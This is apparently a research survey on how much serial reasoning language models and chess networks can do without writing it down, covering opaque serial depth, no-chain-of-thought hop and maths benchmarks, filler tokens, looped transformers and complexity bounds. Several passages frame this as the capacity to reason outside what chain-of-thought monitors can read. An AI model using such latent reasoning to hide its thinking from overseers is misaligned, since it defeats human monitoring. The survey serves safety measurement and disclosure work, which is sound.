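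Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar conflict in a newer Leela network. They approximated its attention and MLP layers with easier-to-interpret components, such as one that responds to squares a bishop can reach. The network processed different candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, it gave a checkmate in one move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. They traced the low probability to features that overrated a defensive weakness. This case shows how heuristics compete, but it doesn't test how far the network can search, because seeing a checkmate in one move takes no deep lookahead.

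Stronger play can also draw on deeper layers without looking further ahead. Maia is an eight-layer network that imitates human players at an adjustable rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined how it handles forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. As the rating setting rose, the most influential attention heads were in deeper layers, though the weights stayed the same. A fork is visible as soon as the knight lands, so the deeper layers may just be better at recognising the pattern.

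### Interventions that would separate search from heuristics

Damaging the representation of a future move shows that the network needs it, but doesn't distinguish search from a stored pattern, which would also fail if part of it were missing. A more informative experiment would insert a specific different result. In the tree task, this would mean replacing the node that a layer has reached with another node and checking whether the model then names the first step toward that node. In chess, it would mean changing the third move from a checkmate to a harmless move, or making a losing line end in checkmate, and predicting which first move the network will switch to. Cruz's experiment with two lines comes closest, but it disturbs one line without specifying a new outcome.

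Jenner and colleagues used a weaker Leela to filter out positions that simple heuristics can solve. The larger network may have learned more detailed heuristics, so its success on the remaining positions is not conclusive evidence of search.

Training data can make shortcuts useless from the start, as in the balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues. For language models, researchers can remove the questions that a direct association would answer. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which removing them cut performance on multi-step questions by nearly a factor of three. In another study, models had learned to ignore the order of arithmetic operations, and their performance collapsed when the premises were shuffled.

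Cruz suggests testing chess networks on slightly different rules. A network that searches could still fail this test, because it learned the old rules during training and receives no input describing the new ones. Unusual positions under the normal rules would be a fairer test, if the best first move depends on what happens several moves later.

If a network searches step by step, versions with more layers should follow longer lines of moves when trained on the same data, and the influence of the fifth and seventh moves should grow. If it relies on patterns, extra layers might raise its rating without extending how far ahead it looks. All the detailed experiments on Leela's lookahead used 15 layers, so they don't show whether depth limits its lookahead to about the seventh move.

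## How many unwritten steps could large language models take, and how many do they take?

Unlike a chess network such as Leela, a large language model can write down intermediate results. Each token it writes can carry a result from its last layer back to its first, so its layers limit only what it can work out between one token and the next. In real models, the number of layers alone doesn't determine that limit, because designs differ in how much computation they put in each layer.

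### The longest path between written tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind propose a measure called opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They draw a model's whole computation as a graph, in which each node is a simple operation and arrows lead to the operations that use its result. They mark the nodes that people can interpret, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens it receives and writes. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two interpretable nodes that passes through no other interpretable node. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens hardly changes it, because each token is an interpretable node and so ends the path.

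Many different graphs can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

$$\text{depth}=\max_{u}\ \min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here *u* stands for an interpretable node, *C* for a circuit that computes it from other interpretable nodes, and *P* for a path through that circuit. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of the model's parameters, which rules out replacing the model with a giant table of answers.

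An operation on two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them, counts as one step. So does a function of a single number, such as setting negative values to zero. Adding up *n* numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ steps. A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output therefore takes nine steps. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and sets negative results to zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights (one step), adds the products (two steps) and sets negative sums to zero (one step). The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes the last three steps.

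For Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, the same method gives 169 steps for a layer with local attention:

| Part of the layer | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|
| Attention | 71 |
| Four normalisations of 17 steps each | 68 |
| MLP | 28 |
| Adding results to the existing vector | 2 |

Normalisation only rescales a vector to a standard size, but it contributes more than twice as many steps as the MLP because it must first square 1,152 numbers and add them up. A layer with global attention takes 181 steps on the longest text the model accepts, because its sums run over more tokens than a local layer's. The model has 22 local and four global layers, and reading the input and producing the output take another 48 steps, so the total is 4,490 steps.

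| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds only eight steps in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

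These figures are upper bounds, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in one circuit and a shallower one may exist. They also wrote a program that derives a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its bounds are 27 to 29% higher than theirs, because it misses simplifications that a person would notice. They used the program to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The bound was 11,268 steps for Gemma and 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts model, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower. But much of the difference comes from the number of layers, which was 48 in Gemma and 28 in the other model.

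### Designs that would raise the limit

The measure is more useful for comparing types of model than for its exact values. In the next table, *L* is the number of layers, *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of the vectors. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning in tokens | *L*(log *n* + log *d*) |
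| Network with recurrent layers in place of attention | (*L* + *n*) log *d* |
| Transformer that reasons for *c* steps in uninterpretable vectors | *cL*(log *n* + log *d*) |
| Model with an uninterpretable memory that lasts from one query to the next | No limit in terms of *L*, *n* and *d* |

With 60 layers, a million tokens and vectors of length 4,096, the first expression gives 1,920 and the second about 12 million. In the recurrent network, a path can go from the start of the text to the end without passing through a written word.

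This bound is far too high for many recurrent layers in current use. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that Mamba, a recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent parallel form whose depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. The recurrent layers of Kimi K3 have a similar parallel form, so they make the model moderately deeper than a standard transformer with the same number of layers, rather than a million steps deep.

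### A number that companies could publish

Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how much their designs allow models to reason without written words, and its version of the measure is meant for that purpose. Anyone who knows a model's architecture and training plan can calculate this measure before training starts, whereas tests of what a model can do can only be run once the model exists. A company that keeps its architecture secret could report the figure as a multiple of a public model's depth.

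Such a figure needs a firm rule for what counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to judgement, but suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a node's contents, or whether training mainly pushed those contents toward human language. Redwood Research uses a permissive version of the second test. Tokens count if the model first learned them by imitating text or other material that people understand, and if nobody has added new symbols or turned the tokens into a code for the model's internal vectors. They still count if later training garbles the written reasoning. A low value therefore means that the model can do only limited work between tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the tokens.

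The two versions also count operations differently. Redwood Research counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step and caps the circuit at 10²⁶ operations. Under these rules, the count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 steps instead of 4,490. The reduction comes from packing two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value, merging successive operations, and computing normalisations alongside other work. The model is the same in both cases, so figures are comparable only if they use the same counting rules.

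For a standard transformer, the new count is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\big).$$

A model with 60 layers and vectors of length 4,096 has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100 when it processes a text of a million tokens. With a single token, the depth would still be about 3,900.

No open model that reasons in written tokens exceeds 17,000 by this count, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This puts a bound on how much depth has grown since GPT-4, but the number of layers can't be calculated from it because OpenAI never published GPT-4's architecture.

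A high step count can also come from trivial work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two repeated normalisations in each of its 61 layers, and each takes about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. Each normalisation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't do any meaningful reasoning. Redwood Research calls counting these steps a flaw in its definition. Ignoring them lowers the model's total count by only a quarter, because the model has other long paths.

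Depth has grown slowly. Among open models, it increases roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Redwood Research expects depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years, if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data in the same way.

### Two hops, three hops and competition maths

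Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, measured how many steps models can take when they have to answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), he used facts that models learned in training, but combined them in ways unlikely to appear in the training data. For example, models had to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died.

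| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. If the fourth hop had reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by the same proportion as the third, the model would still have answered about 19% correctly. The sharper drop suggests a limit after three hops, though we can't tell from the scores whether the number of layers causes it.

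Greenblatt also tested models on competition maths in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Claude Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, based on how long a typical participant in an American high-school competition would need.

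On a broader collection of tasks, Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that time horizons without chain of thought (CoT) doubled roughly every year. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes on these tasks, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to an hour.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so well on the same tasks that the method stopped working properly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports results for 37 benchmarks, 31 of which require an answer of a single token. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the 37. Some of its raw scores, which include lucky guesses, are:

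| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a visual pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London (planning moves of balls between pegs) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

Astra could have scored perfectly on ten lookups without performing them one after another. If the links are in the input, pointer doubling makes ten hops in six layers. Chess puzzles are also ambiguous evidence, since a network can find many winning moves by recognising a pattern. Astra improved only a little on Sudoku, and hard Sudokus are a standard example of serial work, but it improved a great deal on Tower of London, which also requires planning.

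To estimate a time horizon, one fits a curve to success rates on short and long tasks and finds where it crosses 50%. Astra solved nearly all the tasks on some benchmarks, including long ones, but failed at most KenKen puzzles, which people solve quickly. The fitted curve was therefore almost flat. It crossed 50% at two and a half hours, and the estimate had no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to one hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had saturated gave an estimate of nine minutes.

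This result depends heavily on the assumption of total failure. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, and that its performance depends too little on task length for a horizon to make sense. The 80% horizon is more stable, at about one minute without the imaginary benchmarks and one and a half minutes with them. Astra can do some long tasks without writing anything, but across the whole collection it is reliable only on very short ones.

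The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in maths. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Without writing out a solution, Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the equivalent was at most six minutes.

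Minutes of human work can't be converted into serial steps. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, whereas a model can recognise the right one or try several in parallel. A transformer can also do some of the student's written arithmetic in parallel. Steps are easier to count in a chain of recalled facts, because each fact identifies what to look up next.

### Adding one fact at a time

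Subramani tested Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on such chains. In one question, the model has to find the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that takes more steps to resolve:

| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
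|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

All four versions have the same answer, so a lucky fixed guess can't explain why Astra did better on the short ones. Einstein's birthplace is extremely well known, so a gap in Astra's knowledge can't explain the last drop either. The extra step itself seems to cause the failures. But a model guessing among five plausible surname lengths would also score about 20%, so that score is weak evidence that Astra ever completes all six steps.

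Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The test was informal, with 24 prompts and 20 to 50 runs of each. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any run. Astra's lead over Sol was just as clear on questions Subramani wrote himself, which counts against his earlier suspicion that Astra's maths results came from training on the test problems.

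He also notes that people who know the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes. Astra fails some of them, yet it solves maths problems that take a strong student 40 minutes. A time horizon measured on maths problems would therefore badly overestimate how many recalled facts Astra can chain together.

### Does the first hop come first?

If a model makes one hop after another, the intermediate answer should appear in earlier layers than the final one. Biran and colleagues found this order in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They translated a model's internal vectors into words and saw the intermediate person or place appear in early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the question.

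*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes that this order is general. In real-world questions with several hops, the researchers could often read the final answer from the vectors at an earlier layer than the intermediate answers, and this happened more with longer chains. If a question asks about the river in a singer's birthplace, for example, "Tagus" might be readable before "Lisbon". The researchers propose that the early layers recall a broad range of facts connected with the question's words, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the one that fits.

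On this account, the model could answer a four-hop question correctly by raising the probability of many candidates at once and narrowing them down using all parts of the question. This takes fewer serial steps than four lookups in a row, but it should work poorly if the parts of the question are only weakly associated with the answer, as in Subramani's chain from Einstein to a chemical element.

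Answers may not become readable in the order the model computes them. "Lisbon" may be present early in a form that the method can't translate, while "Tagus" may show up because it often occurs near other words in the question. Activation patching is stronger evidence, and in the small models of Yao and colleagues it showed one person after another along the chain. But those models had learned only an invented world, in which the people and answers had no other associations. Large language models do learn such associations, so they may combine them with step-by-step inference.

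### What deeper models do with their extra layers

A model could use additional layers to build on the results of earlier ones or to do the same work in smaller portions. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined which of these happens in models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families.

They found that layers in the second half of a model added much less, relative to the vector already present, than layers in the first half, with a clear change around the middle. Skipping a single layer in the second half also had a much smaller effect on later layers and on the prediction than skipping one in the first half. This suggests that the late layers don't carry out long chains of dependent steps, since skipping one layer in such a chain should disrupt every step after it.

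Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that questions with more hops depend on deeper layers. Such dependence would be expected if models used their depth to combine intermediate results.

Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a deeper model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative position matched best. For example, layers a third of the way up the shallow model best matched layers a third of the way up the deep one. If the deeper model first did everything the shallower one does and then went further, the shallow model's last layers would instead match the deep model's middle layers. The deeper model seems to stretch the same computation over more layers.

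These results show how the models process the inputs in the study, but not the most they can do. A layer that makes small adjustments on most texts could still be essential for a rare, difficult question. The models are also older than those that made the largest gains without written steps. Still, the results suggest that a model with twice as many layers may not take twice as many serial steps.

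### Why models stay so far below the limit

Most of the gap between thousands of steps and four or five hops arises because a step is a much smaller unit than a hop. Gemma 3 27B's 11,662 steps average 188 for each of its 62 layers, and each layer can do only one round of lookups. Ignoring the doubling shortcut, 62 is therefore a better estimate of how many lookups the model can do in sequence.

Even 62 is far more than four or five. Yao and colleagues' small transformers needed only five layers to answer four-hop questions, but they had been trained on many questions of exactly that kind. Large language models get much less of this training. Predicting the next word of ordinary text seldom requires a chain of four facts, and when a problem needs several steps, training to reason teaches models to write them down.

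The limit is tighter for recalled facts if the model stores them in only some of its layers. Suppose a model with 60 layers can recall facts only between layers 10 and 40, and one hop takes ten layers, including the time to piece together a name from several tokens. The model can then make only three hops. The 20 layers above the last recall can turn the result into a word but can't look up anything new.

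Other failures probably have little to do with depth. Subramani gave both models a decoded example and a coded message in which each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. Both failed in all 20 attempts. Once a model has found the rule, it can decode every pair separately, so the task should need few layers for its length. Language models often struggle with individual letters because they read text in larger pieces, and that could be enough to explain the failure.

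Performance without written steps has also improved faster than depth has grown. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every year, while Redwood Research expects depth to increase by about 22% a year. The comparison is rough, since a little extra depth can double the length of a chain if a model has learned to combine jumps. But better training clearly plays a part. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without written steps if they have lower perplexity (predict text more accurately) after their initial training. The same study found that some changes to the architecture also help.

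It is unclear how much each of these contributed to Astra's results. Raschka describes rumours that Astra is a looped transformer. Redwood Research says that the cause is unknown, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Subramani suspects that looping helps more than the added depth alone would, because a model that returns to its early layers gets another chance to look up facts stored there. This would have the same effect as copying late vectors back into earlier layers, as Biran and colleagues did in their experiment. If Subramani is right, a model with only twice the depth of GPT-4 could follow much longer chains of recalled facts.

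## What gives a model more serial steps, and what only adds parallel work?

A model can do more computation than one plain pass provides by looping, writing down intermediate results, processing meaningless extra tokens before it answers, or voting over many separate attempts. All of these increase total computation, but only some allow a longer series of dependent steps.

### Writing down intermediate results

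A written token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can work on it again. Li and colleagues use this to simulate any circuit with a constant-depth transformer that writes one token per gate. Each position stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the MLP combines them, and the model writes the result. A circuit with 10,000 gates takes about 10,000 tokens, whether the circuit is ten levels deep or a thousand.

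That construction can use a different model for every input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves a similar result with one set of weights for all lengths. The transformer in the proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved.

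To simulate the next step, the transformer needs the contents of the current tape cell, so it looks for earlier visits to that cell. Attention can average the moves so far, but it can't directly compute their sum, which would give the cell number. The average alone doesn't identify the cell, because a machine at cell 6 has an average move of 6/8 = 0.75 after eight steps and 6/12 = 0.5 after twelve. The transformer therefore pairs the average with 1 divided by the number of steps (1/8 or 1/12) and rescales the pair to a standard length. The resulting vector depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, which is 6 in both cases, so attention can match the visits.

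How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. If the number of written tokens grows only like log *n*, the model still can't solve anything outside TC0. Li and colleagues show this by having a circuit try all possible chains at once and keep the one the model would have written. With two possible tokens, for example, there are only about a million chains of 20 tokens to try. With about *n* tokens, a transformer can recognise every regular language, and it can solve the A5 word problem by writing the order of the five cups after each move. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including P-complete ones such as evaluating circuits.

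Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that allowing more tokens can make more problems solvable, however many are already allowed. For any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with about *n*^(1+ε) tokens but not with about *n*, and the same holds when starting from more than *n* tokens. The theorem needs no unproved assumption because it builds on a classical result that programs can solve more problems if they have more time.

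Translating between programs and transformers takes extra steps, so that classical result directly shows only that *n*⁹ tokens can solve problems that *n* tokens cannot. Le and colleagues get a finer separation by adding blank symbols to the inputs. They show that if *n*^1.01 tokens were no better than *n*, then *n*^1.02 would be no better than *n*^1.01. Repeating the argument would make *n*⁹ tokens no better than *n*, which contradicts the classical result. The proof does not identify an everyday problem that needs the extra tokens.

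### The cost of written steps

Written steps are slow because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next. A task can also need many more written steps than extra layers. The paper that introduced the *k*-hop task proves that a one-layer transformer has to write at least *k* tokens to make *k* hops, unless *H*·*d*·*p* grows at least in proportion to *N*/*k*⁶. A transformer with about log₂ *k* + 2 layers can make the same hops without writing any tokens. For 16 hops, a transformer needs either about six layers and no written tokens, or one layer and at least 16 written tokens under the same condition.

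With pointer doubling, each layer passes on the jumps from every position at once, whereas a written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits, enough for one address but not for thousands. However, the theorem hardly constrains models of practical width, like the similar bound for recurrent networks, and it does not cover models with two or more layers.

Many short chains can't replace one long chain. Mirtaheri and colleagues study graphs with two separate parts, where the model must decide which of two nodes is connected to a starting node. A single chain of polynomial length can always solve this problem, but if TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is hardly more accurate than a coin flip. Each short chain amounts to a circuit of constant depth, and counting the votes adds only a few more levels.

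A searcher can look up the neighbours of one node at a time in a graph made of two separate paths. If each path has 100 links, a searcher limited to 49 lookups is right exactly half the time. Repeating the search and taking a vote does not help, because none of the attempts gives any information about the answer.

### Extra tokens without content

Padding tokens, also called pause or filler tokens, can be as simple as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Their text is fixed in advance, so the model can process them all in one forward pass. A thousand dots give a 61-layer model a thousand more positions in which to store and combine information, but they don't add any layers.

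With polynomially many extra tokens, constant-depth transformers can compute exactly the functions in AC0 or TC0, depending on their numerical precision. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves this for vectors whose length grows like log *n*.

The proof gives each gate and each wire of a circuit its own pause token. Two transformer layers then compute one level of the circuit. The first layer copies the outputs of earlier gates to the wires leading to the next gates. In the second layer, each gate's position adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the MLP checks whether the sum is high enough to switch the gate on.

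At constant precision, transformers without pause tokens can't solve all of AC0, even if each input length can have its own weights. A circuit that simulates such a transformer needs at most about *nᵏ* gates for some fixed *k*, but some problems in AC0 need more. Pause tokens remove this limit on parallel work, but the extra positions can't always replace extra layers. London and Kanade also prove that, for any fixed number of layers, some larger fixed number allows constant-precision transformers with pause tokens to solve more problems.

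Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, show another way to obtain all of TC0, using one set of weights for all input lengths. To check a logical statement about *k* positions in an input of length *n*, they use about *nᵏ* padding tokens, one for each way of choosing the positions. For example, to find out whether any three numbers in a list of 14 add up to zero, a model can check each of the 364 groups of three at a separate position and then combine the results.

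In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to solve this kind of problem with filler tokens. Training can be the harder part, even for simpler problems. London and Kanade found that two-layer masked transformers learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones with pause tokens, but apparently could not without them.

### Why filler can raise accuracy

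Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two older commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered directly. In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that some newer models do benefit. Without written steps, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition maths problems, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer.

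The gain from filler hardly depended on how the prompt described it. Accuracy was still 50.4% when Greenblatt removed the explanation of the filler, and 51.1% when he described the numbers as distractors. This makes it less likely that filler helps only by changing how the model interprets the prompt.

*Reading Between the Dots* also provides direct evidence that models compute at filler positions. The study tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on fact retrieval, arithmetic and string manipulation. At every position, a model stores keys and values that later positions can read. When the researchers inserted the keys and values from one question's filler positions into another question, the models' answers switched accordingly.

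Parallel work can sometimes shorten a series of dependent steps. Suppose the first step has ten possible results. Ten positions can each carry out the second step for one of these results, while another position works out which result is correct. A later layer then selects the answer for the correct result. This uses fewer layers but more positions, and the number of positions needed grows quickly with each added step, since three steps with ten possible results each have 1,000 combinations.

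Extra positions can also make up for the mask. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a masked transformer with *L* layers can simulate an unmasked one if it has *L*·*n* padding tokens. The padding forms *L* blocks of *n* tokens, and each block can read all of the previous one. Repeating the question, which also improved maths scores in Greenblatt's tests, similarly lets every word in the second copy read all of the first. In the chain of lookups that depends on colours at the end of the text, positions in a second copy could use the colours and apply pointer doubling.

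Neither method helps if a problem needs more rounds than the model has layers, however many positions are available.

### Loops and unwritten vectors

A looped transformer really does have more layers in sequence, although it stores no additional weights. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the depth of a model with *p* layers before the loop, *k* layers inside it and *l* layers after it. If the model repeats the loop *r* times, its depth is

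$$p+kr+l.$$

Huginn-0125, an experimental language model, has eight stored layers and runs the middle four in a loop. Repeating the loop 32 times gives 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, compared with 93 in the much larger Kimi K3.

A fixed number of loops still leaves a model inside TC0, as any fixed number of layers does. It can solve a larger class of problems only if the number of loops grows with the input length *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomial padding and about (log *n*)ᵈ loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. TCᵈ circuits use the same gates as TC0 circuits, but their depth can grow like (log *n*)ᵈ. Svete and colleagues show the result also holds for softmax attention and for vectors of different lengths. With constant precision, the corresponding class is ACᵈ, which has no majority gates.

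| Extra computation | Amount for inputs of length *n* | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Only problems in TC0 |
| Written tokens | Order of log *n* | Only problems in TC0 |
| Written tokens | Order of *n* | All regular languages and some others |
| Written tokens | Polynomial | Exactly P |
| Padding tokens | Polynomial | Exactly TC0 |
| Padding tokens and loops | Polynomial padding, order of (log *n*)ᵈ loops | Exactly TCᵈ |

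A transformer that loops its layers on the order of log *n* times, where *n* is the input length, can solve graph connectivity and evaluate Boolean formulas. Looping them (log *n*)ᵈ times, for any fixed *d*, is still not enough to solve P-complete problems, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. A transformer that writes intermediate tokens can solve the problems in P because it can generate polynomially many tokens, one after another.

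Continuous latent reasoning also adds serial steps. The model feeds a vector from one pass into the next instead of choosing a token. Each vector adds another pass through all the layers, just as a written token does, but it can carry far more information. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits. He et al. point out that this may reduce the number of steps a task takes, but the number must still grow with the input if the task is outside TC0.

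The same reasoning applies to diffusion language models, which produce a whole draft and revise it several times. Each revision adds serial steps, but revising more words at once only adds parallel work. A model trained to skip its chain of thought and answer immediately has no more serial steps than any other model with the same number of layers.

Current looped models differ mainly in what they repeat and when they stop. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes general language models that repeat a block a chosen number of times, small puzzle solvers that keep refining their current answer, and models that stop when their internal state settles. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a model that refines a fixed set of vectors together instead of producing them one by one. Its number of serial steps depends on the number of refinements, not the number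 of vectors.

Training may not make good use of the added depth. For example, the looped models of Jerad and colleagues often failed on Boolean formulas that looped transformers can evaluate in theory. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), loops can replace a substantial part of a written chain, but the model then gets less guidance. If a model does ten steps per token, the training text shows only every tenth result, and next-word prediction gives no direct feedback on the nine in between. The paper suggests also training the model on selected intermediate states.

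### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues study how accurate a trained model can be if it loses the content of its written steps. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of constant depth can reach on it. For depth *d* and inputs of length *n*, the ceiling is

$$\text{shallow}_n(d,s)=\max_{C}\ \Pr\big[C(x,r)=y(x)\big].$$

*C* is a circuit with at most *nˢ* gates of the kinds allowed in TC0, *x* is a random input, *r* is random bits that the circuit can use, and *y*(*x*) is the correct answer. The values of *d* and *s* must stay fixed as *n* grows, because otherwise a large enough lookup table would always reach 100%.

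A transformer that runs a constant number of times, including the random choice of tokens, is such a circuit. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling. He and colleagues calculate ceilings for the task of combining a random sequence of moves from different groups:

| Group | Possible results | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 (turns of a dial with 60 places) | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
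| A4 × Z5 (even rearrangements of four objects, plus turns of a dial with five places) | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| S5 (all rearrangements of five objects) | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5 (even rearrangements of five objects) | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

For S5, a circuit can count the odd rearrangements to tell whether the result is odd or even. This rules out half of the 120 possible results, leaving a 1 in 60 chance of guessing correctly. A5 has no such shortcut. He et al. call a task "maximally serial" if its accuracy ceiling is no better than guessing, and "average-case serial" if the ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed amount.

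Both conditions are stricter than being outside TC0, which means only that every TC0 circuit family gets some inputs wrong. For example, if nearly all the A5 sequences in a test contained at most three moves that changed anything, a constant-depth circuit could find those moves and combine them. It would score close to 1 on accuracy, even though the A5 word problem is outside TC0 (assuming TC0 differs from NC1).

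The paper proves three theorems about transformers that write a chain of thought:

- **Necessity.** If something that does not depend on the chain's content replaces the chain, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The replacement can be filler, random tokens or a copy of the question. Producing it and then running the model once more takes only constant depth.
- **Depth.** No computation of constant depth can closely imitate the chains of a model whose accuracy is above the ceiling. He and colleagues measure the difference between two sources of chains on a scale from 0, if they write the same chains equally often, to 1, if they never write the same chain. For a model with 90% accuracy on a task with a ceiling of 20%, the difference from any such imitation is at least 0.7.
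- **Locality.** Once the chain is complete, a circuit of constant depth can read the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does. All the serial work beyond one pass has to happen while the model is writing the chain.

The Depth theorem means that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a fixed number of tokens without losing accuracy. Locality limits what a separate model can check in one pass over a written solution. If the solution lists the order of the cups after every move, the model can verify it by checking each move separately, but it can't reliably check a step that leaves out a long serial calculation.

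The three theorems rely only on the proof that constant-depth circuits can simulate a forward pass, not on the assumption that TC0 differs from NC1. The ceilings for A5 and S5 do depend on that assumption. If TC0 equalled NC1, both ceilings would be 1, and the theorems would no longer predict any loss on these tasks. The ordinary assumption gives the ceilings for infinitely many sequence lengths, so He and colleagues use a slightly stronger version to state them for all sufficiently long sequences.

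The proof of the A5 ceiling must also rule out circuits that fail on some sequences but do well on most. It does this by inserting random moves between the moves of a difficult sequence, so that the whole looks like a random sequence. Each inserted move is next to its reversal, so the two cancel, and the moves added at the ends are known, so the original result can be recovered. A circuit that did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences could therefore solve any sequence if it were run on many randomized versions and the answers were compared.

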